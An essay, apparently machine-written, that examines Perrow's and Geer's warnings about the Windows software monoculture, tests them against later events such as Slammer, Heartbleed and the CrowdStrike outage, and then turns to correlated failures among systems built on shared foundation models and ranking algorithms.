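# Charles Perrow on the Windows monoculture as a precedent for foundation models

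## What did Perrow argue about Windows?

In the early 2000s, more than nine in ten personal computers ran Microsoft Windows, and several security specialists warned that one flaw in it could disable most of them at once. Critics of the AI industry now make a similar argument about foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses, because a few of these models underlie many products. The Windows warning is more than twenty years old, so we can check it against what happened.

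Windows is an operating system, the software that runs a computer's hardware and supports its other programs. Security writers use the term "software monoculture" for a population of computers that run the same software and so share its flaws. The warning concerned worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, and the slow spread of patches, the corrections a seller issues for software already in use. In *The Next Catastrophe*, the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow (2007) took the idea of a monoculture from computer security and made it part of a general account of why disasters grow. Perrow died in 2019 and did not write about foundation models; other people have drawn that comparison.

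### The 2003 report

Perrow built on *CyberInsecurity*, a report that Geer, Pfleeger and five other security specialists published on 24 September 2003. The report started from Windows' market share. One research firm put Windows at 94 percent of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002, and another put its share above 97 percent.

They reasoned that an attack on computers threatens a whole society in two cases. It may hit a machine that is unique and indispensable, such as the one that handles emergency calls, or it may spread uncontrollably from machine to machine, which they called cascade failure. A government can surround a few unique machines with trained staff, but not millions of home and office computers, whose owners are not security experts and should not have to be. The worms NIMDA and Slammer spread quickly through such machines because they "did not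 have to guess much about the target computers".

The authors argued that customers stayed with Windows because leaving was too hard. They called this lock-in and traced it to tight integration, which means building components into one another so that they are hard to remove, replace or isolate. Microsoft kept the connections between its programs and Windows complex and undocumented so that it could change them at will and rivals could not use them. People who had saved their documents in Microsoft's Office programs needed Office to open them, and in practice they needed Windows to run Office. Anyone who exchanged files with Office users faced the same pressure. As evidence that good engineering did not require such tight integration, the authors pointed to Apple's Safari browser, which Apple had built as an easily replaceable component.

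They also argued that integration made Windows more flawed, but their reasoning here is weaker. They reasoned that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, estimated that Microsoft's operating systems contained four to six times as much code as competing ones, and concluded, without counting flaws, that one should assume 15 to 35 times as many. Their evidence on patching is stronger. Microsoft had issued 39 patches by the middle of September 2003, about one every six days, and the patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited was six months old when the worm struck. Ordinary users often did not understand patches, and operators of critical systems feared that a hasty one would break something.

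Their boldest proposal was that no operating system should run on more than 50 percent of the machines in a critical industry or in a government. They wrote that this "would moot monoculture risk", which seems too strong, since a worm could still disable half the machines. They also did not explain why they chose 50 percent rather than 30. They wanted governments to make Microsoft publish its interfaces and offer Office on rival systems, so that customers could switch. Microsoft's chief security strategist, Scott Charney, later objected to "forced diversity" in a debate that Fisher (2004) reported in *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*.

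The publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had an interest in the matter because its members included Microsoft's competitors. It had also warned against software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. According to Fisher (2003), in *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims*, the association said the authors had reached their conclusions independently, and the authors said it had not paid them. A second association, which included Microsoft but not its competitors, replied that human error caused most security problems and recommended more training for IT staff. Perrow thought this response was familiar. He wrote that managers blame the operator first after almost any accident, when they should ask what in the system made the mistake easy.

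Daniel Geer, the lead author, lost his job over the report. He was chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy that had Microsoft as a client. On Thursday, the day after publication, @stake announced that he had left and gave Tuesday as his last day. Its officials told Fisher that they had not known of the paper until it appeared and that Microsoft had not pressured them. Microsoft also denied any part in the dismissal. According to the digital-rights group EDRi (2003), @stake said that Geer had released the report without approval. An unnamed @stake official instead told Verton (2003), in *@stake fired its CTO for co-authoring the document*, that it was "a matter of ethics and respect for clients". Geer answered that the company's statements could not all be true, since he had introduced himself to reporters as an @stake employee on Wednesday. He told Fisher (2003), in *Security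 Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*, that whether Microsoft was involved "will be forever impossible to ascertain". @stake's research director accepted that diversity was a standard principle of defence and objected only to the report's framing of it.

### Shared flaws and useless spares

Perrow discusses Windows as part of a wider argument in *The Next Catastrophe*, which also covers hurricanes, chemical plants, nuclear reactors and the power grid. His advice for all of them is to shrink the targets, because organisations will always fail at some point and smaller targets limit the harm. On pages 6 and 7 of the 2007 edition he names three sources of vulnerability: concentrations of energy (such as explosive or toxic stocks), of people in risky places, and of economic and political power. He puts the Windows monoculture in the third group, with the electricity industry and beef and milk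 production. In chapter 8, "Concentration and Terror on the Internet", he explains why economic power concentrated in at least the case of Windows, although *A web of disasters waiting to occur*, the 2007 review in Times Higher Education, complained that he never explains why it concentrates.

He begins that chapter by comparing the Internet to a safely designed highway, with wide curves, good lighting and sensible speed limits, where many of the cars roll over easily or explode in a collision. The network is reliable because no central authority runs it and a message can take many routes. The machines people attach to it are the weak part, and 90 to 95 percent of them used operating systems from one company.

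Following Geer and colleagues, Perrow distinguished redundancy from risk diversification as ways to keep a threatened system running. Redundancy means having spare components that take over when one fails, like the diesel generator at a nuclear plant. It protects only if the spare does not share the fault, and a second Windows computer shares every flaw of the first. To protect against a worm, an owner therefore needs risk diversification, which means using different kinds of system so that one flaw cannot disable them all. Geer and colleagues had compared this to planting more than one crop. Perrow added that a computer attacker is worse than a blight, because the attacker can choose the disease, the moment and the method of delivery, and the Internet spreads it in microseconds.

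He was fairly careful not to overstate the problem. A worm that erased hard drives could in theory wipe out nearly every unprotected machine, but nothing close to that had happened, and most of the machines only handled e-mail and web browsing. Attacks on servers, the computers that supply services to other computers, mattered more, and Microsoft had no monopoly there. By the time of *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (Perrow, 2011), he was also stressing the variety in the rest of the network.

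His most alarming case is the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In January 2003 the Slammer worm disabled a safety monitoring system there for nearly five hours, and the plant's process computer was down for six. The worm also disrupted communications on the control networks of at least five other utilities. In a later draft, *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Perrow (2008) added that the plant was off-line at the time and that the company's business network had several Internet connections that bypassed the control-room firewall. Someone close to the case gave him another version, in which a consultant plugged in an infected laptop. Perrow wrote that there could have been a nuclear disaster if the plant had been running, but he did not work out what else would have had to go wrong.

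The case shows that a flaw in a mass-market product can reach a place where it might kill people, but it is weaker evidence about the Windows monopoly. Slammer exploited a flaw in SQL Server, Microsoft's database product, rather than in the desktop system with the 95 percent share. Someone had also left a way around the firewall. Perrow partly concedes the point when he writes that an industry that neglected its own protection is as much to blame as Windows if attackers take over its control systems.

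He also made a mistake about Slammer's cost. On page 254 he attributes nearly $30 billion of damage in one week to the worm, citing the 2003 report, and on page 258 he repeats the figure without naming a worm. In the report, Geer and colleagues give that estimate, which came from a London security firm, for a different worm, SoBig, and they do not say that the damage fell within a week. The monoculture argument does not depend on the number, but it was Perrow's main evidence that firewalls were not enough. The reviewer in American Scientist (2008) found other factual errors in the book and criticised its heavy reliance on newspapers.

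### Complexity, integration and market share

Perrow explained why Windows was so vulnerable using normal-accident theory, which he developed from his 1979 paper on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The theory concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another through feedback loops and multiple uses, rather than in sequence as on an assembly line. In a tightly coupled system, nobody can stop or reverse a process once it is under way, or substitute another part. Designers guard against the failure of any single component, but they cannot foresee two or three small failures combining in an unexpected way, and tight coupling lets the result spread before anyone understands it. Such accidents are rare, but Perrow called them "normal" because they are built into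 the design.

Perrow thought Windows had both properties. His 2008 draft quotes an example from a critic, though Perrow admits he does not know how reliable the critic is. Microsoft's e-mail program, Outlook, used code from its web browser, Internet Explorer, to display formatted messages, and both programs were deeply integrated with Windows. A flaw in the browser was therefore also a flaw in the e-mail program, and an attacker who exploited either could reach the operating system. The alternative is modular design, in which engineers build a system from separable parts connected by defined interfaces. They can then test each part alone, and a fault in one is less likely to spread to others.

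The Windows case does not fit Perrow's theory perfectly. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to play safe, so he excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima. A worm's author wants it to spread, and by Perrow's own account Microsoft accepted weak security for commercial reasons. The part of the theory he applies to Windows is its account of how a fault spreads.

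He also tends to conflate two dangers that can occur separately: many machines sharing a flaw, and a flaw in one component of a machine exposing the rest. A perfectly modular operating system would still be a monoculture if it ran on 95 percent of computers, and a badly tangled one would not be a monoculture if it ran on only 5 percent. Breaking up the market deals with the first danger, and redesigning the product deals with the second.

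Perrow linked Windows' integrated design to Microsoft's market power. When Microsoft built its browser into Windows, it said efficiency required the integration, but a federal court rejected that claim. Perrow thought market share was the likelier motive, since customers mostly use whatever they cannot uninstall. A modular Windows would have let competitors offer a better browser or music player as a plug-in. It would also have taken longer to design, because simple designs are hardest to produce for products that do complicated things. He thought it unreasonable to expect a profit-seeking company to accept that delay and open its product to rivals when the loss of security fell on users and cost the company very little.

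Customers could hardly punish Microsoft. The 2008 draft includes a 1997 memo in which a Microsoft manager told Bill Gates that the cost of switching had given customers "the patience to stick with Windows through all our mistakes". Large buyers were in much the same position. Most of the 22 agencies in the new Department of Homeland Security had run only Microsoft software, and the department signed a $90 million contract with the company for about 140,000 users. Three weeks later, a critical flaw was found in nearly every version of Windows.

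### Six systems instead of one

On page 267, Perrow asks the reader to imagine users spread over half a dozen operating systems, with as many word processors. No virus could disable all six systems, and the loss of one would be unlikely to bring down the others. He puts the number of personal computers running Windows at 330 million. If those were divided equally among six systems, a flaw in one system would expose about 55 million computers. Attackers would also have to split their effort.

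Perrow argued that the makers would keep their systems interoperable because customers would insist on exchanging files. A nuclear plant could then install three different systems and have true redundancy. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given week. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one week out of a million. If one flaw can bring down all three, they fail together in one week out of a hundred, as often as a single system would fail alone.

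So the scheme depends on the six systems really being different, and there is reason to doubt they would be. Damir Rajnovic, of the network company Cisco, pointed out to Perrow that vendors reuse one another's code. Many relied on OpenSSL, a free encryption toolkit, and each time a flaw was found in it, a string of companies had to issue fixes. Perrow accepted the point but considered shared code a small problem compared with Microsoft's integration. He may be right about the flaws inside Windows, but a single flaw could still affect all three systems in the plant if they contain the same toolkit.

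Perrow also expected the six makers to compete on security, with the most exposed customers moving to the safest system and the other makers catching up. His evidence was that in 2004 attackers were exploiting an unpatched flaw in Internet Explorer 54 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for its smaller rival, Firefox. The gap probably arose partly because Mozilla, Firefox's maker, patched faster and partly because attackers targeted the browser with the most users. But two pages after the thought experiment, Perrow writes that secure systems still brought "no great commercial advantage". If so, six makers might neglect security about as much as one did, and the gain would come from diversity alone.

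### The remedies

Most of Perrow's proposals are meant to create the missing demand for security. The US government accounted for around 42 percent of spending on software and computing services, so it could create a market for secure products by refusing to buy anything else. Massachusetts had made a start in 2005 by requiring an open document format on about 50,000 state computers. It did so to save money, because the switch would cost roughly $5 million, compared with $50 million for the next version of Office. The rule reduced the state's lock-in to Windows, though the computers still ran it.

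He also wanted courts to hold sellers liable for security failures. He did not expect this soon, because both the Clinton and Bush administrations had declined to regulate, and he thought producers would pass much of the cost on to consumers. He took the idea of compulsory incident reporting from two economists, Hahn and Layne-Farrar. The government would publish only totals, to avoid exposing individual victims. Hahn and Layne-Farrar acknowledged that reports can also tip off attackers. They suggested insurance modeled on car insurance, with premiums that depend on how well a company protects itself.

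Perrow also discussed proposals to break up Microsoft. Thomas Penfield Jackson, the judge in the antitrust case, had recommended separating Windows from the applications business, but an appeals court rejected the plan. Geer and colleagues thought such a split "of little value", since it would leave two monopolies where there had been one. Perrow likewise objected that it left the Windows monopoly intact. He preferred a plan from a group of prominent economists to create three competing Windows companies and a fourth company for the applications. The three Windows companies would have strong reasons to stay compatible, and would compete on reliability and security.

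Splitting Microsoft into three companies has obvious appeal as a cure for monopoly, but it would reduce the monoculture slowly, if at all. On the day of the split, all three companies would be selling the same code, so a worm written for one company's product would run on the others. They would become safer as a group only as their products diverged, and the need to stay compatible would limit that. The 50 percent ceiling would not necessarily have reduced Microsoft's power over its remaining customers, but it would have directly limited the number of machines that shared a flaw.

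Geer and colleagues wrote in their 2003 report that their comments would apply to any company as dominant as Microsoft, and Perrow also thought the danger extended beyond Microsoft. He hoped the rise of services that let people rent computing power and programs over the Internet might end the Windows monopoly. But on page 273 he warned that a company like Google could launch a "virtual computer" of this kind, with its own integrated features, and come to dominate the market as Microsoft had. It might then have no more need to attend to security than Microsoft did, and he thought it wise to make security flaws grounds for liability suits before that happened.

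## Did the Windows warning hold up?

Suppose each of Perrow's six operating systems has a 10 percent chance a year of an attack that disables every machine running it. If everyone uses the same system, the chance of losing every machine in a given year is 10 percent. If the six systems have equal shares and fail independently, the chance that all six fail in the same year is one in a million (0.1 to the sixth power), but the chance that at least one fails rises to 47 percent (1 minus 0.9 to the sixth power).

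Diversity prevents total loss but leaves the expected loss at 10 percent of the machines a year, because each of the six systems has a 10 percent chance of taking a sixth of the machines with it. It is still worthwhile if losing every machine at once is more than six times as bad as losing a sixth of them. That is probably true for a society, since the surviving machines can take over some of the work. But diversity is worse for a company that needs all six systems to operate, because it would stop in 47 percent of years instead of 10 percent.

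The sum treats attacks as random, but attackers choose their targets. Six small targets offer less reward than one big one, which should discourage some attackers, but a determined one can prepare for several systems. Microsoft's Scott Charney made this point in a 2004 debate with Geer. According to an audience member's notes, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (cdevers, 2004), Charney said an attacker could write one program that hit both Windows and Linux, or launch two attacks at once. He thought only millions of platforms would make a real difference. That seems too pessimistic, since every extra system forces the attacker to find another flaw, though two systems would hardly stop a hostile government.

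The calculation also assumes that the six systems share no code. If all six contain the same encryption toolkit, and the toolkit has a 1 percent chance a year of a disabling flaw, the chance of losing everything is at least 1 percent, which is ten thousand times the figure for independent systems. Links between systems can also spread damage. A Google employee at the debate said that an attack through Windows machines could swamp the company's Unix servers with traffic, even though the servers did not have the flaw. Geer answered that limiting bandwidth could help.

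Geer (2005), in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, cited some support for a ceiling on market share. Sean Gorman at George Mason University had found that the danger rose sharply once one platform reached 43 percent of the machines communicating with one another. If that is right, the 50 percent ceiling in the 2003 report was slightly too high.

### The cost of diversity

*Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003) presents both sides. Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft argued that companies standardise because one kind of computer is cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and because they would otherwise have to develop their custom programs separately for every system they used. He compared this to an airline, which does not buy as many types of aircraft as possible to guard against a design fault grounding one of them. He also thought the comparison with living things favoured Microsoft, because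 all organisms share the same basic biochemistry and vary mainly in their defences, as computers do in their firewalls and antivirus programs.

In a speech for the 2004 debate, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, Geer (2004) agreed that diversity was expensive but said that insecurity cost more. He gave no figures for either. His answer on biochemistry is better. He said that the few components all life shares have no unneeded connections, and that organisms defend them more strongly than anything else. Windows, with a web browser built into it, did not fit that description.

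Most companies sided with Aucsmith. Continental Airlines considered diversifying after the Slammer worm disrupted it in 2003. Its security director, Andre Gold, told eWeek that the airline would have needed specialised staff for each kind of system (*IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006). Three years after the report, Windows still had 97 percent of the desktop market. A company counts its own costs but ignores the risk its infected machines pose to others, so these choices do not show that diversity would have been worse for society.

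A cheaper way to protect the most important machines is to disconnect them. Randal Picker, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *Cyber Security* (2004) that forced variety in software would be very expensive and that isolating key systems from the public network would protect them better. Microsoft funded some of his research, but the Davis-Besse case supports his argument for isolation, since proper isolation would have kept Slammer out whatever software the plant ran.

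Microsoft also found a way to add diversity without giving up any market share. In 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would place key data at random positions in each machine's memory. Many worms work by feeding a program more data than it has room for, so that the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and the attacker has to know what is stored where. When the positions are random, an attack that works on one machine often fails on another. Geer told eWeek that he felt "total vindication". The change did vindicate the argument that identical machines are easier to attack, but it also showed that customers could get some of the benefit of diversity without leaving Windows.

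### Different programs with the same mistakes

David Parnas, a computer scientist known for his work on modular design, doubted that different systems would fail separately. Writing in Communications of the ACM, he used the example of two pumps to explain four conditions under which diversity makes a system more reliable. One pump must be enough to do the job, the failure of one must not make the other more likely to fail, their designs must differ fundamentally, and they must work well together. He thought computer systems met none of these conditions. When a Canadian tax system failed, nobody could file a return, and it would not have helped if the Irish tax system had been running on different software. Linux, Unix and Apple's system were very similar, and their developers and Microsoft's had learned from one another. Even programmers who work separately, he wrote, often overlook the same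 situations and produce "diverse programs that fail on the same cases".

Good experimental evidence supports this last claim. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested a method in which several teams write the same program and a vote among the results decides the output. The method's advocates assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson had students write 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from one specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. To be accepted, each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests.

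The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and checked the results against a program they had already tested several million times. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the cases. But the failures coincided far more often than independence would predict, and on some cases eight programs failed together. Every program was right more than 99 percent of the time. Even if all 27 had failed on 1 percent of cases, the chance of eight failing together anywhere in a million tests would have been less than 1 in 5,000 if the failures were independent.

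Shared difficulty probably explains much of this, since the students gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. Diversity can still help. Eight failures out of 27 leave a correct majority, though three programs picked at random would have about a one in five chance of lacking one on such a case. The experiment also covered only accidental errors in a small program written by students, so it doesn't show how often two commercial operating systems share a flaw that an attacker could use.

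Geer does not seem to have answered Parnas directly. He came closest in *A Rubicon*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, where he repeated that redundancy does not stop a deliberate attacker and called for mechanisms "that do not share common modes of failure". He accepted Parnas's standard but did not show that real systems can meet it. According to Shape of Code, in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are experimenting again with writing many versions of a program because language models write code so cheaply, but the lower cost does not solve the problem that Knight and Leveson found.

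### Why was the damage not worse?

Marcus Ranum, a security specialist, denied that there was a Windows monoculture. In a passage that Geer quoted in the 2004 debate, Ranum said that his computer's security depended on its patches, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus program as well as on Windows, and that no two machines had the same combination. Ranum (2005), in *Re: MJR on Linux/OSS*, called the whole concept "ridiculous". Geer replied that Ranum had confused a monoculture with a set of clones. Machines that differ can still form a monoculture if the proportion with a common vulnerability passes a critical threshold, which people may recognise only after crossing it.

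Geer was right about the definition, but Ranum's point helps explain what happened next. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report with six others, still thought in 2006 that the danger was growing. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he named three flaws in the report's analysis. One was that computers vary far more than potatoes do. The Storm worm, which Schneier called particularly virulent, reached between 1 and 10 million machines out of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1 percent. The others had up-to-date antivirus software, were behind different firewalls, or differed in some other way that happened to protect them.

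Schneier also thought the report had played down the cost of diversity, and that experts could secure one system better than less expert staff could secure two. Finally, he objected that an organisation can achieve only a little diversity. Potatoes in South America come in hundreds of varieties, whereas a company might use two operating systems, and two is "little better than one". A network with two systems also has the flaws of both. This objection is right for an intruder who needs only one way in, but less so for a worm meant to disable everything, since half the machines would survive. Schneier still considered monocultures dangerous, but thought protecting the existing one mattered more.

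By 2011 Perrow was asking much the same question in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, where he wondered why a monoculture with 90 percent of operating systems had not led to vastly more crashes, theft and damage to infrastructure. His answer, close to Schneier's first point and partly in the same words, was that the operating system is only one part of a larger system, and users have millions of different combinations of antivirus software, networks, firewalls and servers. He called this "an inescapable modularity". A state that wanted to cause a nuclear meltdown would need extraordinary resources and would still hit only one target.

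This was a large concession, because in 2007 Perrow had presented modularity mainly as something Windows lacked. He still criticized Windows' integrated design, citing studies by Alan MacCormack and colleagues, who measured how far a change in one component of a program affects the others. They found that open-source programs were generally more modular than proprietary ones, and that a rewrite of the Mozilla browser made it more modular than Linux. They could not examine Windows, because Microsoft kept the core of its code private, and they did not study attacks. Their results therefore make Perrow's account of integration more plausible but don't confirm it for Windows.

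Other explanations for the lack of a catastrophe have little to do with variety. Securosis wrote in *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) that companies had become good at recovery, restoring their data from backups, patching the flaw and moving on. It also credited Microsoft with taking security seriously and dramatically improving its products. If the 2003 warning encouraged that, it deserves part of the credit for the outcome. Attackers' motives also changed. In *A Rubicon*, Geer described a shift in about 2006 from vandals and braggarts to professionals working for money, who want the machines they capture to keep running.

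Geer may have overestimated the problem because of an arithmetic error. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, he took an estimate that attackers captured 30,000 computers a day, assumed each stayed captured for 100 days, and divided by 200 million computers. He got 15 percent, which he said felt high, but the correct answer is 1.5 percent.

The worms WannaCry and NotPetya came closer to what the 2003 report had warned of. Both spread in 2017, partly through a flaw in Windows' file-sharing code that Microsoft had already patched. WannaCry disrupted British hospitals, and NotPetya made the computers it infected unusable, including many at large companies. But neither disabled more than a small fraction of the world's Windows machines.

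In his 2011 article, Perrow also predicted that a software failure, accidental or deliberate, might kill 1,000 people or more in "five or ten years perhaps". The ten years ended in December 2021, and no single software failure appears to have killed that many. The nearest case may be the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Flight-control software acting on faulty sensor readings repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, which had nothing to do with a shared operating system. Perrow hedged the forecast, so its failure does not refute his theory, but it suggests that he still overestimated the danger after making his concession. He still expected cloud computing to help, and did not repeat his earlier warning about a cloud monopoly.

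### The CrowdStrike failure

In July 2024 many Windows computers around the world did fail at once, but because of a faulty update rather than a worm. CrowdStrike, which sells security software to businesses, sent the update to its customers automatically, and machines that installed it crashed and could not restart properly. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The number of devices is within Schneier's range for the Storm worm, but the disruption was severe because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services.

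Airlines grounded planes, and hospitals could not open medical records. Roslyn Layton, writing in ProMarket, cited a cyber insurer's estimate that Fortune 500 companies had lost $5.4 billion, which excludes losses at smaller firms. Delta, which cancelled about 5,000 flights, hired a lawyer to recover $500 million from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. According to CrowdStrike, 99 percent of the affected systems were running again by 31 July.

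The failure supports what Perrow and the 2003 report said about tight integration. The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* explained that Windows gives security tools special privileges, which let a bug in CrowdStrike's update crash the whole machine. A bug in an ordinary program would usually have crashed only that program. Jason Arbon, a software tester whom Layton consulted, recommended keeping as much of the product as possible outside the operating system, which is a modular remedy. He also advised sending each update to a few machines first.

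The CrowdStrike outage gives much less support to the argument about market share. CrowdStrike had only 18.5 percent of its market in 2023, according to The New Republic, which is below both the 50 percent ceiling and Gorman's 43 percent threshold. Windows' dominance still played some part. The update did not crash Macs or Linux machines, so an airline with half its computers on one of those systems would have kept that half running. But more than 99 percent of Windows machines were unaffected, because they did not run CrowdStrike's software.

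The case also provides little evidence about attackers. No machine infected another, so the failure was correlated but did not cascade. Layton argued that concentration also protects customers, because a large security company can defend them against hostile states better than they could themselves. She quoted the computer scientists Fred Schneider and Kenneth Birman, who wrote that diversity "multiplies the number of distinct attacks" that can compromise some part of a system. The 47 percent in the calculation above reflects this effect. One well-defended system might suit a company worried mainly about theft better than a hospital worried about losing every computer at once.

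### Shared components

By 2014, Geer had stopped treating Windows as the main problem. In *Heartbleed as Metaphor*, published in Lawfare that year, he wrote that the danger to critical infrastructure now came from "small devices and the chips which run them". Most home routers on sale, for example, ran software that was years out of date and that buyers could not update. An attacker could take one over without the owner noticing.

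The essay responded to Heartbleed, a coding error in OpenSSL, the encryption toolkit that Damir Rajnovic had mentioned to Perrow. Geer did not think the error had spread widely enough to count as an Internet-scale monoculture, yet fixing it was slow and costly. Heartbleed suggests that Rajnovic was closer to the truth about shared code than Perrow was. Geer still insisted that failures without a monoculture were "merely local tragedies", which is hard to reconcile with the CrowdStrike outage.

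A buyer can in principle avoid a shared component by choosing products built without it, but a shared standard is harder to avoid because computers have to follow the same rules to communicate. In the 2004 debate, Geer denied that a protocol could be a monoculture. When flaws turned up in SNMP, a protocol for managing networks, he suggested that the real problem was nearly everyone's use of the same code to implement part of it. Cryptography is a harder case for him, because the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December 2026 lie in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, so separately written programs that use the same method share them. The remedy is to move everyone to new standards.

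## Do AI systems built on the same foundation model fail together?

Many AI products also share a component, the foundation model they are built on. Companies train it further on their own examples, or give it instructions, so that it can screen job applications, answer customers or write code. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" and used "homogenization" for the way many applications were converging on the same methods, and increasingly on the same models. Almost all the best language systems at the time were adapted from a few models such as BERT. Improving one of those models could improve everything built on it, and a flaw could spread in the same way.

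A flaw passes from the base model to a product because adaptation usually keeps most of what the base model has learned. Image models, for example, often learn to recognise cows partly by the green grass behind them, so they can miss a cow on a beach. A product built on such a model will probably make the same mistake unless the adaptation happens to correct it. Flaws like this are hard to find in advance, and the developer may not know about them, because the model picked them up in training and no programmer wrote them.

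Bommasani and colleagues warned that if several critical functions relied on the same model, those functions and their failsafes could all fail together. Perrow made the same point about redundancy.

They also compared the foundation model's role in security to that of an operating system. An attack that works on a base model may also work on the products built from it. But a developer whose model is used in thousands of products can spend far more on defence than the maker of any one product could, and all the products can inherit the improvement. Layton made much the same case for large security companies.

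They wrote that "homogenization is not inevitable". Developers can broaden the range of views in their training data, and companies can add constraints when they adapt a model. The same model also behaves differently when it takes on different personas. They offered these mainly as subjects for research. Personas seem the weakest, because telling a model to answer as a different person may change its opinions but won't supply knowledge it lacks.

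### How much came from the Windows debate?

Very little of this work draws directly on the argument about Windows. The 2021 report on foundation models cites neither Perrow nor Geer, so its authors seem to have reached the comparison with operating systems independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, mention computer security, but the only source they cite on it is a 2009 article by Birman and Schneider, the computer scientists whom Layton quoted on the drawbacks of diversity. Their other comparisons are with farming and with credit scoring before the financial crisis.

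Geer and Perrow worried that one flaw would stop many machines at once, whereas the AI researchers' work on algorithms mostly concerns machines that keep running and make the same bad decisions.

### A better algorithm and worse choices

Kleinberg and Raghavan define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They show that it can do harm without any attack or sudden change in conditions, and even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

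In their main case, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate's true value is the same for both firms, but the firms see only an imperfect ranking. Each firm can make its own ranking or use a more accurate one from a vendor. The firms' own rankings have independent errors, while the vendor gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, each takes the highest candidate still available on its list, and candidates always accept.

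Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57.1 percent of the time, and the vendor's algorithm does so 59.8 percent of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors in which each additional pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a constant factor. Under that model, the average value of the person a firm hires is as follows.

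| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it and get 6.18 each. They would have got 6.21 each if both had kept their own rankings, because a second, independent ranking gives a good candidate another chance. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7 percent of the time when the firms share a list and 11.6 percent when they use separate ones.

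The loss in this example is tiny, and it arises only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3 and 60.5 percent of the time. Below that range, the firms would not both adopt the algorithm, and above it, the algorithm's accuracy would outweigh the lost independence. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example in which the loss is about 4 percent, and one with three firms in which it is again very small.

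Their theorem needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first candidate must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm must do better when its rival chooses less accurately. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every other model of error. In one well-known alternative, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another a firm can do better by using its rival's ranking. The result therefore shows that sharing can be harmful, but not that it usually is.

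This harm leaves employers with slightly worse hires year after year, and they might never notice it, whereas the harm Perrow feared, a worm that disabled most of the world's computers, would be obvious within hours.

### Rejected everywhere

Sharing a model can also harm the people it is used to evaluate. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, all three reject 0.8 percent of those applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they share one model and apply it in the same way, all three reject the same 20 percent, which is 25 times as many.

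Applicants face an average of 0.6 wrongful rejections each in both cases. Sharing concentrates those rejections on fewer people, so the proportion of applicants who are never wrongly rejected rises from 51 to 80 percent. As with the six operating systems, diversity spreads the damage without reducing the average. An applicant who needs only one job should prefer independent errors.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call it outcome homogenization when the same people get a bad result from every system they deal with. They had in mind vendors such as HireVue, which supplied hiring tools to more than 700 companies. Their measure divides the proportion of people whom every system fails by the proportion expected if the failures were independent. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. If three employers used the same model and it wrongly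 rejected 20 percent of applicants, the value would be 25. The value can be very high even when the problem is rare. If the shared model wrongly rejected only 1 percent of applicants, the value would be 10,000.

They began with shared training data. One dataset covered 1,000 German credit contracts, and another held US census survey records for 3.6 million people. From the census data they trained models to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. In one condition, the models for the different tasks were all trained on the same people's records, while in the other, each model was trained on a separate random sample of the same size.

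Models that shared data generally failed the same people more often, but overall error rates were nearly identical, so an auditor who checked only each model's accuracy would have missed the difference. The pattern had exceptions, and it weakened as the samples grew, since large random samples from one population resemble one another anyway. The overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to chance, so a check for racial bias alone could miss people whom every system fails.

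The results for shared models were mixed. For images, the researchers tested models on two tasks, detecting earrings and detecting necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some models started from CLIP, a foundation model for images and text, and others were trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs alone. The models trained from scratch failed together more, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They suggested that CLIP's much broader training had kept the models built on it from learning the peculiarities of the celebrity photographs.

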